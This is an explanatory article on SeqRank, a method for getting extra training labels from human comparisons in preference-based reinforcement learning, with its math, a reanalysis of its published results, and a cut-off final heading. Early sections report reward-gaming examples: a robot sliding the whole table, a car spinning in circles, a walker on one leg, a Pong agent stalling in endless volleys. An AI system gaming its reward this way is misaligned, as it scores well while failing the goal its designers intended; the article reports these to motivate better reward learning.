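# SeqRank: Sequential Preference Ranking for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning

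## What problem does SeqRank address, and which methods does it build on?

SeqRank is a way of collecting human comparisons of behaviour to train a robot or simulated agent. Hwang, Lee and colleagues introduced it in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (NeurIPS 2023). Earlier methods got one training label from each human answer. SeqRank compares each new clip of behaviour with one the person has already judged, so it can infer additional labels without asking more questions. For example, if the person prefers clip A to B and B to C, SeqRank infers that they prefer A to C.

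### Why people compare behaviour instead of writing a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes a state, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy, the rule that picks actions, to increase the total reward over time.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation of the real goal often produces behaviour that scores well without achieving that goal. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues,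 2019) describes two such cases in simulation: a robot meant to slide a block along a table learned to slide the whole table, and a car rewarded for high speed learned to spin in circles.

Tuning rewards by hand is still slow work. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for a simulated lunar lander. Those who worked unaided changed their weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on the results touched down on the pad in only 20% of trials. A running score of how well the weights agreed with an expert's preferences raised that to 63%, but the practitioners who had it still made 44 changes. (The groups had five and six members, so the percentages are rough.)

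A person could instead demonstrate the task if they can control the robot well enough to do it, but people find it hard to steer a seven-joint arm from a keyboard. Saying which of two attempts looks better is much easier.

### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano and colleagues turned such judgements into a training loop. The agent acts under its current policy while the program records states and actions. The program cuts short segments from the recording, one to two seconds long in the original experiments, and shows a person two of them. The person picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give higher total scores to the segments that people preferred. The policy trains on those scores as rewards, which changes the agent's behaviour, and the person then compares segments of the new behaviour.

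Muslimani and colleagues group SeqRank with most preference-based methods, which keep this loop and add ways to use less feedback or improve the policy's learning.

People have to keep answering questions while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the answers at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. Later methods therefore collect answers in feedback sessions spread over training and update the reward model after each session.

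Human time is the scarce resource in preference-based reinforcement learning. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer a typical question, and training on 700 answers nearly matched training on the true reward across a set of simulated robot tasks. Training on Atari games used 5,500 answers.

The mathematics of the reward model is short. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for its score for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$ for the total over a segment $\sigma$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores, gives the predicted probability that a person prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$:

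$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

Chess ratings rest on the same idea: the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. To fit the reward model, the program compares these predictions with the actual answers and minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labelled pairs. With $y=1$ if the person preferred $\sigma^1$ and $y=0$ if the person preferred $\sigma^2$, the loss for one pair is

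$$L=-\left[\,y\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+(1-y)\log P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\right]$$

Suppose the model gives the first segment a total of 2 and the second a total of 1. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.73$. If the person prefers the first, the loss is $-\ln 0.73\approx 0.31$, and training widens the gap a little; at a gap of 2 the loss would be 0.13. If the person prefers the second, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the totals in the opposite direction nearly three times as hard as in the first case.

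The formula uses only the difference between the two segments' totals. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so an answer cannot show whether both segments were good or both were bad. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) object to comparisons for this reason and because each one conveys a single bit of information. They instead have people rate one behaviour at a time ("bad", "neutral", "good"). SeqRank still uses comparisons but is designed to get more information from each one.

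### The simulated teacher

Most experiments in this literature use a simulated teacher instead of people. The standard test tasks come with a true reward $r$, which the researchers hide from the agent. The simulated teacher adds up $r$ over each of the two segments and picks the one with the larger sum. It answers thousands of questions instantly, and the researchers can evaluate the finished policy with the same reward. Hwang and colleagues use such a teacher in their simulation experiments.

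A simulated teacher's answers tend to be more useful for learning than a person's. In the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, though on one task they did better, apparently because the instructions told people to favour a robot that stood upright. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with less perfect simulated teachers. One draws its answers at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it often prefers the worse segment when the two are close. Another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Others put more weight on the end of a segment, call similar segments equal, or skip a question when neither segment shows good behaviour. The two learning methods in the benchmark did fairly well with teachers whose labels were correct, and often badly with the two that made errors.

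SeqRank needs transitive preferences, and a teacher that compares sums of one fixed reward always provides them.

### Three earlier ways to save feedback

PEBBLE, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net, which date from 2021 and 2022, represent the state of the field before SeqRank. Each reduces the need for human feedback at a different stage of the training loop.

**PEBBLE** (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) improves the clips that people compare and makes better use of old experience. An untrained agent acts almost aimlessly, so its first clips look similar and a person has little basis for preferring one. PEBBLE therefore trains the agent for a while before asking any questions. During this phase, the agent earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states, equal to the logarithm of the distance from its current state to the $k$-th nearest state in its stored experience. After 10,000 steps, its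 behaviour is varied enough for the first questions to be useful.

The other saving comes from the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy methods, which learn from fresh experience and then discard it, because these work better when the reward keeps changing. But on-policy methods need a lot of experience. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that stores experience in a replay buffer and reuses it. The stored rewards come from older versions of the reward model, so PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every stored step each time the model changes. This relabelling takes some computation but no human time.

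Given 1,400 answers, PEBBLE did as well on simulated walking and running tasks as SAC did with the true reward. Lee and colleagues also trained a two-legged walker on the benchmark's hand-written reward, and it earned top scores while walking on one leg. It walked on both legs when they trained it with 200 answers from a human instead.

**SURF** (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) also trains the reward model on segment pairs from the replay buffer that nobody has judged. The reward model predicts the answer for each pair, and SURF treats the prediction as a real label if its probability exceeds a threshold of 0.99 or, on some tasks, 0.999. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.99 requires a gap of about 4.6 between the two totals, and 0.999 requires about 6.9, so the pair in the example above, with its gap of 1, would not get a label. The strictness seems to matter, since on the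 walking task where Park and colleagues varied the threshold, results were much the same from 0.97 upwards and worse at 0.95.

SURF's second technique is to crop a random stretch from each segment of a pair and keep the pair's label. This assumes that a person's preference would stay the same if the clips started and stopped at slightly different points. Both stretches have the same length because reward totals over different numbers of steps would not be comparable.

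On a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF matched SAC trained on the true reward after 400 answers, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. It is less clear how large SURF's advantage is on other tasks. SURF also reports large gains over PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks, but Meta-Reward-Net reran both methods on those tasks and got almost the same returns from each.

**Meta-Reward-Net**, by Liu, Bai and colleagues, changes the reward model's training objective. SAC maintains a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state. This Q-function can also predict which of two segments is preferred, by putting its values at the first step of each segment into the Bradley-Terry formula. Poor predictions mean that the reward model has trained the Q-function badly, and the prediction error can be used to correct the reward model.

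The correction goes like this:

1. The program makes a copy of the Q-function and trains the copy for one step on the current reward model's scores.
2. It measures how well the copy predicts the answers that people have already given, using the cross-entropy loss.
3. It traces that loss back through the copy's training step to the parameters of the reward model, and adjusts them to reduce it.
4. It updates the real Q-function and the policy with the adjusted rewards.

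This is bi-level optimisation, in which an inner problem (learning a Q-function and a policy from the rewards) is nested inside an outer one (finding rewards that lead to a good Q-function). The reward model is also still trained with the ordinary loss on its own predictions. The Q-value is a loose proxy for the quality of a clip, since it also counts reward that would come after the clip ends. Even so, Liu and colleagues, who built the method on PEBBLE, found clear gains when answers were few. On the two tasks where they varied the budget from 100 to 2,000 answers, its advantage over PEBBLE and SURF shrank as the budget grew.

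### Where SeqRank fits

All of these methods still get one label from each human answer. The program draws a separate pair of segments for each question, so the person compares $2N$ segments to give $N$ answers, and no answer is connected to another.

After the first question, SeqRank asks the person to compare each new segment, the challenger, with one they have already seen, the defender. Depending on the variant, the defender is either the segment seen most recently or the best so far. $N$ answers therefore need only $N+1$ segments, and chains of answers imply labels for pairs that nobody compared. Hwang and colleagues measure the gain as feedback efficiency, the number of labelled pairs divided by the number of feedbacks. Conventional pairwise comparison has a feedback efficiency of 1.

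SURF also trains on labels that no person gave. It takes them from the reward model's predictions, so they are as reliable as that model and can only reinforce what it already predicts. SeqRank deduces its extra labels from the person's answers. These labels are accurate if those answers were accurate and the person's preferences are transitive. Because they don't depend on the reward model's predictions, they can correct its mistakes.

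The labels SeqRank infers by transitivity add no new information from the person. The reward model gives each segment a single total reward, so if it ranks A above B and B above C, it already ranks A above C. The inferred label still adds weight in training, and it helps most while the model has the order wrong.

Because SeqRank changes only the choice of pairs and the set of labels, the rest of the loop can stay the same. Hwang and colleagues ran it on top of PEBBLE and Meta-Reward-Net, and nothing in its design rules out SURF. However, all three earlier methods can pick pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, whereas the analysis of SeqRank assumes that segments come uniformly at random from the buffer. How much uniform sampling hurts probably depends on the task. Lee and colleagues found that picking uncertain pairs helped on a four-legged walker and made no difference on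 two simpler bodies.

A more obvious way to get several labels from one question is to show more segments and ask for a ranking. A full ranking of three segments settles three pairs, and a ranking of five settles ten. Palan and colleagues did this with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best of all $n$ segments, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Leaving out a constant for how noisy the person is, the probability of the order $\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \succ \dots \succ \sigma_n$ is

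$$P=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{R(\sigma_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{n}e^{R(\sigma_j)}}$$

With two segments, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. In simulated driving and lunar landing, learning the reward was faster from full rankings than from the favourite alone, and ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five.

Those answers were simulated, so they can't show whether ranking tires people. Palan and colleagues also ran a study with 15 human participants, but it used a simpler version of their system without the ranking step, so it did not test how people cope with ranking. Hwang and colleagues argue that people cope poorly because they must hold several clips in mind at once. The theoretical benefit of longer lists is also uncertain. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) point out that the guarantees in several earlier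 analyses of ranking feedback do not improve with more options, and can even get worse.

Palan and colleagues also proposed Iterated Correction, which looks very similar to SeqRank. The first question shows the person's own demonstration beside two new trajectories, and each later question shows the trajectory they liked best beside two more. SeqRank's best-so-far variant also carries the winner forward, but it needs no demonstration and adds only one new trajectory at a time. The person never has to rank anything, because the program assembles whatever ranking the answers imply.

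## How does SeqRank choose its questions and infer extra labels?

SeqRank's two variants are sequential comparison, which takes the most recent segment as the defender, and root comparison, which takes the best so far. Both rest on three assumptions that Hwang and colleagues state at the outset:

- Uniformness: the program samples every segment uniformly at random from the replay buffer.
- Completeness: for any two segments, the person prefers one to the other, so there are no ties and no "can't tell".
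- Transitivity: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C.

Completeness and transitivity justify the inferred labels. Uniformness is needed only to count them, because it makes every quality ordering of the sampled segments equally likely.

### The two procedures

In a feedback session of $N$ answers, sequential comparison works like this:

1. Sample two segments and ask the person which is better.
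2. Sample a new segment, the challenger. The defender is the segment sampled just before it, whether that one won or lost.
3. Ask the person which of the two is better.
4. If the result goes the same way as the previous one (a second win in a row for the newcomer, or a second loss), the challenger extends a run. Label it against every earlier segment in that run.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the person has given $N$ answers, then train the reward model on all the labelled pairs.

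A run is a series of segments in which each is preferred to the one before it, or each is less preferred than the one before it. When the direction changes, the run ends and a new one starts from the segment at the turning point.

Root comparison keeps a tree instead of a chain:

1. Sample two segments and ask which is better. The winner becomes the root of the tree and the loser becomes its child.
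2. Sample a challenger and ask the person to compare it with the root.
3. If the challenger wins, it becomes the new root, with the old root as its child. Infer that it also beats everything below the old root.
4. If the challenger loses, it becomes a child of the root. This gives one label and nothing to infer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the person has given $N$ answers, then train the reward model as before.

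The questions in sequential comparison don't depend on the answers, so a program could list them all in advance, whereas root comparison needs each answer before it can choose the next question. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that methods of this kind need control over which questions people get, so neither variant can add labels to an old set of unrelated comparisons.

The paper is inconsistent about how root comparison finds the best segment. Its formula picks the segment with the highest total reward under the current reward model, but its text and tree use the person's answers, as in the steps above. The two rules agree if the reward model already ranks the segments correctly, which it won't do early in training. If the model picks a defender that has already lost to the root, a challenger that beats this defender might still be worse than the root. The program then can't put the challenger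 at the top of the tree, so it infers fewer labels. The averages that Hwang and colleagues prove for root comparison require choosing the best segment by the person's answers.

For 100 answers, either variant needs 101 segments, while pairwise comparison needs 200. Hwang and colleagues say this reduces the load on the person's memory. But the reward model also learns from about half as many different segments, so the extra labels have to make up for a smaller sample of the agent's behaviour.

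### A ten-segment example

Hwang and colleagues illustrate both variants with ten segments whose true rewards, in the order sampled, are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. The person answers questions about nine of the 45 possible pairs.

Sequential comparison asks about each neighbouring pair in the list. The answers form five runs:

| Run | Labelled pairs |
| --- | --- |
| 2 < 5 | 1 |
| 5 > 1 | 1 |
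| 1 < 8 | 1 |
| 8 > 6 > 4 > 3 | 6 |
| 3 < 7 < 9 < 10 | 6 |

That makes 15 labelled pairs, nine from the person and six inferred. These labels still don't determine whether 8 or 10 is better, because the only path between them goes down to 3 and back up.

Root comparison asks about 2 and 5, then 5 and 1, then 5 and 8. The segment with reward 8 then beats 6, 4, 3 and 7 before losing to 9, which loses to 10. The finished tree looks like this:

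```
10
└── 9
    └── 8
        ├── 5
        │   ├── 2
        │   └── 1
        ├── 6
        ├── 4
        ├── 3
        └── 7
```

Every segment ranks above everything below it on its own branch. Segment 10 therefore ranks above nine others, 9 above eight, 8 above seven and 5 above two, which gives 26 labelled pairs from the same nine answers. The other 19 pairs stay unknown. Most of them are pairs of losing segments, such as 6, 4, 3 and 7, which the tree doesn't order relative to one another. Each label from root comparison involves a segment that was the best at some point, so the reward model gets a lot of information about what separates the best segments from the rest and little about the differences among mediocre ones.

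### How many labels does an answer give on average?

The example is a lucky one for root comparison. Its average is easy to derive. When the $n$-th segment arrives, there are $n-1$ segments in the tree. Since all orderings are equally likely, it is the best so far with probability $1/n$, and then it adds $n-1$ labelled pairs. Otherwise it loses to the root and adds one. The expected number of new pairs is

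$$\frac{1}{n}(n-1)+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot 1=\frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

Adding this up over $M$ segments gives the paper's Theorem 2:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{M}\frac{2(n-1)}{n}=2(M-H_M),\qquad H_M=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1M$$

Ten segments therefore give 14.1 pairs on average, well below the 26 in the example. Dividing 14.1 by the nine answers gives a feedback efficiency of 1.57. The efficiency rises to 1.92 at 100 answers and approaches 2 as the session gets longer, because $H_M$ grows only logarithmically.

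The number of pairs varies a lot between sessions because a late winner adds a label against every earlier segment. With 100 answers, the average is 192 pairs and the standard deviation is 68. If the best segment is among the first two, every later challenger loses and the efficiency is exactly 1. This has probability $2/M$, or one in five for a session with ten segments. If every challenger wins, the program can label all $N(N+1)/2$ pairs. Sequential comparison has the same best and worst cases. It reaches the best when quality rises or falls steadily throughout the session, and the worst when wins and losses alternate.

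Hwang and colleagues derive a recurrence for the average efficiency of sequential comparison and solve it to show that the efficiency tends to $1/(e-2)\approx 1.392$. The "at least 39.2%" improvement in their abstract comes from this limit. The figure seems slightly too low. The check that follows is a new calculation, not a published correction.

The program can label two segments exactly when the whole stretch between them, ends included, is a single run. A stretch of $k$ segments has $k!$ equally likely orderings, and two of these are runs (one rising, one falling), so the probability is $2/k!$. Among $M$ segments there are $M-k+1$ stretches of length $k$. The expected number of labelled pairs is therefore

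$$\sum_{k=2}^{M}(M-k+1)\,\frac{2}{k!}$$

Per answer, this tends to $2\left(\frac{1}{2!}+\frac{1}{3!}+\dots\right)=2(e-2)\approx 1.437$.

The average for four segments can be checked by hand. Canfield and Wilf (2006), in *Counting Permutations by Their Runs Up and Down*, group the 24 orderings of four items by number of runs: 2 have one run, 12 have two and 10 have three. An ordering with one run gives six labelled pairs, one with two runs gives four, and one with three runs gives three. The total is $2\times 6+12\times 4+10\times 3=90$, so the average is $90/24=3.75$, which matches the formula above. The SeqRank paper's recurrence gives 3.722.

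The gap arises because the recurrence removes the first run and treats the remaining segments, starting with the one at the turning point, as a fresh random sample. But a segment that ends a rising run is a peak, so the next run has more room than usual to keep falling. Of the eight orderings of four segments that go up and then down, three (37.5%) go down again at the last step, whereas the recurrence uses one third.

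Reese (2023), in *Runs in Sequences of Random Ordered Variables*, proves the same kind of result for rising runs alone. The first run in a random sequence follows a different distribution from the later ones. If there are no ties, the formulas give an average length of $e-1\approx 1.72$ for the first run and 2 for the others.

The correction slightly raises the gain of SeqRank's sequential variant over pairwise comparison in a long session, from 39% to about 44%. The table shows the average number of labelled pairs per answer.

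| Answers in the session | Sequential, paper's recurrence | Sequential, direct count | Root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| 9 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 1.43 | 1.92 |
| Limit | 1.392 | 1.437 | 2 |

Root comparison's advantage is slight in short sessions. The analysis starts a new chain or tree in each session, so root comparison yields about 192 pairs from 100 answers in one session, but about 160 from ten sessions of ten answers each.

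These numbers would change if the teacher could call two segments equal. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) repeat the figure of 1.392 in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, but they measured about 2.2 for SeqRank in experiments that allowed ties, presumably because a tie doesn't break a run.

### What the overlap between pairs costs

Feedback efficiency counts labels, but labels that share segments are less informative than the same number of separate ones, because an unusual segment in the tree affects every pair that contains it. The usual theory of how well a model generalises assumes independent training examples, so Hwang and colleagues need a version that allows for overlap.

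The paper uses a dependency graph in which each labelled pair is a point, and a line joins two pairs that depend on each other because they share a segment. The important quantity is the maximum degree $\Delta$, the largest number of lines at any one point. In pairwise comparison, $\Delta$ is 0. In the ten-segment example, it is 8 under sequential comparison, because the pair of 8 and 3 overlaps with 8 of the other 14 pairs. Under root comparison it is 16, because the pair of 10 and 9 overlaps with 16 of the other 25.

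*Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) surveys the general approach, which divides dependent examples into groups whose members are independent of one another. If the dependence graph has maximum degree $\Delta$, then $\Delta+1$ groups are always enough, because each example in turn can be put in a group that contains none of its neighbours. $S$ overlapping pairs then count for roughly as much as $S/(\Delta+1)$ independent ones.

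Theorem 3 of the SeqRank paper has this form. The empirical risk $\hat{\mathcal L}$ is the reward model's average loss on its training pairs, and the true risk $\mathcal L$ is its expected loss on new ones. With high probability,

$$\mathcal L\le\hat{\mathcal L}+C\sqrt{\frac{\Delta+1}{S}}$$

where $S$ is the total number of labelled pairs over all sessions and $C$ depends on the number of segments per session and on the required confidence. Inferring more labels raises $S$, which tightens the bound, but it also raises $\Delta$, which loosens it.

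To see which effect wins, Hwang and colleagues bound $\Delta$ for each variant and let the number of training iterations $T$ grow, with one feedback session of $M$ segments per iteration. For fixed $M$, the gap between the two risks shrinks at these rates:

| Method | Rate |
| --- | --- |
| Pairwise | $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$ |
| Sequential | $\sqrt{(\ln T)^2/T}$ |
| Root | $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$ |

Sequential comparison has an extra logarithm in its rate because the longest run observed grows with the number of sessions. Root comparison appears to match the baseline's rate, which the paper presents as an advantage of root comparison, but the match depends on holding $M$ fixed. The bound on $\Delta$ for root comparison is close to $2M$, which counts as a constant in the rate however large $M$ is.

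With actual numbers, the order of the two variants reverses. For 100 sessions of 100 answers each, at 99% confidence, the paper's formulas bound $\Delta$ at about 11 for sequential comparison and 198 for root comparison. Sequential comparison's roughly 14,300 labelled pairs then count as about 1,200 independent ones, and root comparison's 19,200 count as fewer than 100. These worst-case figures are surely far too pessimistic, since the bound treats every pair as if it were the one most dependent on the others. Still, the theorem gives no reason to prefer root comparison at realistic sizes. Hwang and colleagues found that root comparison gave the most accurate reward model in practice, and they leave a tighter bound to future work.

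The pairs SeqRank asks about and the pairs it infers labels for may also differ in distribution. *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which the SeqRank analysis draws on, assumes that all training examples have the same distribution, even if they depend on one another. But inferred pairs tend to be further apart in quality, so their labels are mostly the easy ones. If rewards are spread evenly over some range, two random segments differ by a third of the range on average, while the two ends of a three-segment run differ by half of it.

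### Does the theory promise faster learning?

Hwang and colleagues also argue that the reward model fits its training data faster with SeqRank. The empirical risk falls in proportion to $1/U$, where $U$ is the number of updates to the model. The paper sets $U$ to the number of labelled pairs divided by the batch size, so more labels mean more updates and a faster fit. This relies on one pass through the data. Someone using pairwise comparison could get more updates by training on the same answers twice, without taking more human time.

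The paper proves that over enough sessions, efficiency is very likely to exceed half its expected value. This lower bound is 0.696 for sequential comparison and 1 for root comparison. Neither exceeds the efficiency of pairwise comparison, which is always 1. Both methods already reach at least 1 because each answer labels at least the pair the person was asked about. The evidence for a gain in labels is therefore the average efficiency, which is solid if the three assumptions hold. The theory assumes a teacher who never makes mistakes, so it does not account for wrong answers, which can spread errors to the labels inferred from them.

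In theory, therefore, SeqRank's reward model fits its labels faster than the baseline's, but its worst-case bound on generalising to new pairs is at best equal to the baseline's. Hwang and colleagues judge, based on their experiments, that the faster fit matters more than the bound.

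## How much did SeqRank improve learning in its authors' experiments?

Root comparison beat pairwise comparison on all 11 simulated tasks that Hwang and colleagues tried. The gain was large on a few tasks and modest or uncertain on the rest. Sequential comparison did slightly better than pairwise comparison overall, but on three of the six manipulation tasks it did no better or worse. The three methods ranked in the same order in smaller tests with people and with a real robot arm.

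### The simulated tasks

Five of the tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), a standard collection of simulated bodies that learn to move. Each episode has a maximum total reward of 1,000. The other six tasks come from Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm handles everyday objects and performance is measured by success rate.

Hwang and colleagues trained each method 10 times per task, using a different random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) each time. A simulated teacher that never makes mistakes answered the questions. All three ways of choosing pairs used Meta-Reward-Net and the same number of answers. The "oracle", SAC trained directly on the true reward, serves as an upper bound.

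The first table gives the mean reward per episode after training on the locomotion tasks, with the standard deviation across the 10 runs.

| Task | Answers | Root | Sequential | Pairwise | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker walk | 400 | 907.5 ± 66.2 | 883.7 ± 71.9 | 862.5 ± 85.3 | 957.3 ± 2.3 |
| Cheetah run | 200 | 739.4 ± 100.8 | 715.8 ± 117.4 | 690.2 ± 93.2 | 886.9 ± 43.2 |
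| Quadruped walk | 1,000 | 728.8 ± 274.1 | 479.5 ± 234.7 | 353.5 ± 183.9 | 843.3 ± 247.3 |
| Humanoid walk | 40,000 | 163.8 ± 71.6 | 141.3 ± 34.4 | 114.3 ± 80.5 | 272.5 ± 117.0 |
| Hopper hop | 4,000 | 100.1 ± 70.7 | 37.3 ± 59.8 | 26.2 ± 37.0 | 273.5 ± 47.0 |

The second gives success rates on the manipulation tasks, in percent.

| Task | Answers | Root | Sequential | Pairwise | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
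| Button press | 10,000 | 97.6 ± 5.6 | 97.0 ± 4.3 | 95.6 ± 7.6 | 99.3 ± 0.9 |
| Door open | 10,000 | 97.8 ± 5.0 | 77.4 ± 40.8 | 77.9 ± 41.3 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Drawer open | 20,000 | 89.9 ± 31.6 | 72.0 ± 45.4 | 65.3 ± 41.6 | 99.9 ± 0.3 |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | 88.0 ± 31.0 | 55.7 ± 48.1 | 68.4 ± 35.2 | 88.8 ± 29.9 |
| Window open | 1,000 | 70.7 ± 40.8 | 66.1 ± 36.5 | 55.9 ± 45.1 | 99.9 ± 0.3 |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 48.8 ± 41.2 | 30.8 ± 35.4 | 31.0 ± 24.7 | 91.5 ± 26.5 |

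Root comparison nearly matched the oracle at opening the door and sweeping an object into a hole, but stayed far below it on the hopper and hammer tasks.

### What the 29% and 25% measure

According to the abstract, root comparison improves performance by 29.0% on locomotion and 25.0% on manipulation. The 29.0% comes from adding up the mean rewards on the five locomotion tasks, which total 2,046.7 with pairwise comparison and 2,639.6 with root comparison. Tasks with large rewards therefore dominate the figure, and quadruped walk alone accounts for 63% of the gain. The total for the other four tasks rises by 12.9%.

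Other ways of averaging give quite different numbers. The mean of the five percentage gains is 89%, mainly because the hopper's reward nearly quadruples from a very low base. Expressing rewards as a share of the oracle's makes the tasks more comparable, and the average share is 52% for pairwise comparison and 72% for root comparison.

The 25.0% gain on manipulation tasks is relative. Mean success rises from 65.7% to 82.1%, or 16.5 percentage points, so the failure rate falls by almost half.

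By the same calculations, sequential comparison gains 10.3% on locomotion and 1.2% on manipulation, where its mean success rate is less than one point above the baseline's. It does worse than pairwise comparison on three manipulation tasks, by half a point or less on the door and hammer tasks and by 12.7 points on the "sweep into" task.

### How much could be chance?

The deviations in the tables describe how much single runs differ. The uncertainty of a mean is smaller and shrinks with the number of runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a mean, $s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation and $n$ the number of runs. For the gap between two methods with 10 runs each, the standard error is

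$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{10}}$$

On quadruped walk this is $\sqrt{(183.9^2+274.1^2)/10}\approx 104$, so root comparison's lead of 375 is 3.6 standard errors. A gap of about two is the usual threshold for calling a difference statistically significant. Hopper hop also passes, at 2.9. On the other nine tasks the lead is between 0.7 and 1.5 standard errors, so none of them would be convincing alone. (These are new calculations from the printed figures.)

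Testing 11 tasks also makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance, a problem that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns about. After the standard correction for 11 tests, the result for quadruped walk is still statistically significant, but the result for hopper hop isn't.

The tasks together are much stronger evidence than any one of them alone. If root and pairwise comparison were equally good, root comparison would win all 11 tasks only about once in 2,000 tries. Its average lead of 16.5 points on the manipulation tasks has a standard error of about 6, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 28 points. So the improvement on these tasks is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

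Hwang and colleagues give no confidence interval for either headline figure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) had recommended computing such intervals for averages over tasks by resampling the runs. More runs would also help, since *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, concludes that only a few runs per task may rarely allow a rigorous comparison.

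Normal-theory intervals also fit the manipulation results only roughly, because many runs either learn the task or fail completely. On drawer open, root comparison had a mean success rate of 89.9 with a standard deviation of 31.6. Since success rates must lie between 0 and 100, this is possible only if nine runs opened the drawer almost every time and one almost never did. Pairwise comparison's result on door open, 77.9 ± 41.3, looks like about eight successful runs and two failures. Root comparison had no failed run there, so its lead of 20 points may be due to two runs out of ten. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests plotting the individual runs because agents trained by the same algorithm can behave very differently from seed to seed.

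The example runs that Hwang and colleagues chose for their slides make the advantage look bigger than it is. In the quadruped example, the pairwise agent earns 112 and the root agent 934, a gap of 822, whereas the averages differ by 375. For walker walk, the examples differ by 255 and the averages by 45. In both cases, the pairwise example is well below the pairwise average and the root example is well above the root average.

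### Is root comparison more stable?

Hwang and colleagues say that root comparison is more stable than sequential comparison on locomotion, judging by the standard deviations across runs. But in their table, root comparison has a higher standard deviation than sequential comparison on three of the five tasks (quadruped, humanoid and hopper). Its average standard deviation over the five tasks is 117, compared with 104 for sequential comparison and 96 for pairwise.

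A more charitable reading is that the paper means the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean, since a method that earns more reward has more room to vary. By that measure, root comparison varies less than sequential comparison on every locomotion task except humanoid walk. The paper's wording, however, refers to the plain standard deviation.

The stability claim is better supported on the manipulation tasks, where root comparison has the lowest deviation on average (26 points, against 33 for pairwise and 35 for sequential). But it has the lowest deviation on only three of the six tasks, and the highest on hammer. Part of the reduction also comes from better performance, since success rates close to 100% can't vary much.

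### Do the inferred labels explain the gain?

Unlike the baseline, root comparison trains on inferred labels and keeps comparing new segments with the best one so far. The main experiments don't test these two changes separately. A run that chose comparisons the same way as root comparison but trained only on the direct answers would show how much the inferred labels contribute.

In a long session, sequential comparison infers a little under half as many extra labels per answer as root comparison. Its gain on locomotion is about 36% of root comparison's, roughly in line with the extra labels, but its gain on manipulation is only 5% of root comparison's. The number of labels therefore seems a poor explanation for the manipulation results, and comparing each new segment with the best one so far, as root comparison does, may matter more there. This evidence is only suggestive because results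 vary widely between runs.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that sequential comparison gave weak results on manipulation tasks because it generalises poorly to new pairs. Their theorem gives little support for this, since at realistic session sizes its bound is better for sequential comparison than for root comparison.

They also varied the number of answers on quadruped walk from 100 to 4,000. With more answers, both SeqRank variants earned more reward and varied less between runs, and root comparison eventually earned more than the oracle. Hwang and colleagues explain that a learned reward can give the agent useful guidance at more time steps than the true reward does. Some of the lead could also be due to chance, because the oracle's runs had a standard deviation of 247 on this task.

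Apart from this test, the simulated comparisons hold the number of answers fixed, so they measure how much better the agent performs. They do not directly measure how many fewer answers SeqRank would need to reach a given level of performance.

### What were PEBBLE and SURF compared with?

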